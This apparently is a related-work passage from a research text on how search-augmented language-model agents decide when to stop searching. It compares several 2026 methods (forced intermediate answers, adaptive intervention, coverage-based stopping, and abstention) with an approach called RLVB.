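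*AutoSearch* (2026) proposes a stopping target for search agents based on forced answers. After every search step, a program prompts the agent for an intermediate answer, and the target is the first step at which that answer is correct. The total reward is highest if the agent stops there and lower if it searches less or more. But a lucky intermediate answer would set the target too early. In the cups game, an agent that guessed cup 4 after two lifts and happened to be right would learn to stop while two cups were still possible.

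*Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes another method, which intervenes during the training episode. When an agent tries to stop, the program instructs it to search for one more step if recent searches have been useful but the model is not yet confident in the correct answer. Once several searches in a row have added little, the program instructs the agent to stop searching. Like the check that rejects a first answer, this method gives the agent another chance to gather evidence, but only when the search still seems productive.

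*HALT* (2026) bases the stopping decision on whether the retrieved text covers each part of the question, which is closer to RLVB's idea of sufficient evidence. With models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, it mainly reduced unnecessary searches while largely preserving accuracy. The experiments used questions with clear parts and a closed collection of documents, so they provide little evidence about searches on the open web.

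Sometimes the agent can't find enough evidence, however long it searches. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) therefore describes a search task in which "not enough information" is a valid final output. RLVB's tasks don't have this option. An agent that has used all its moves on Pro-Worlds and still has three possible pictures left can only guess, although reporting all three would be more useful.
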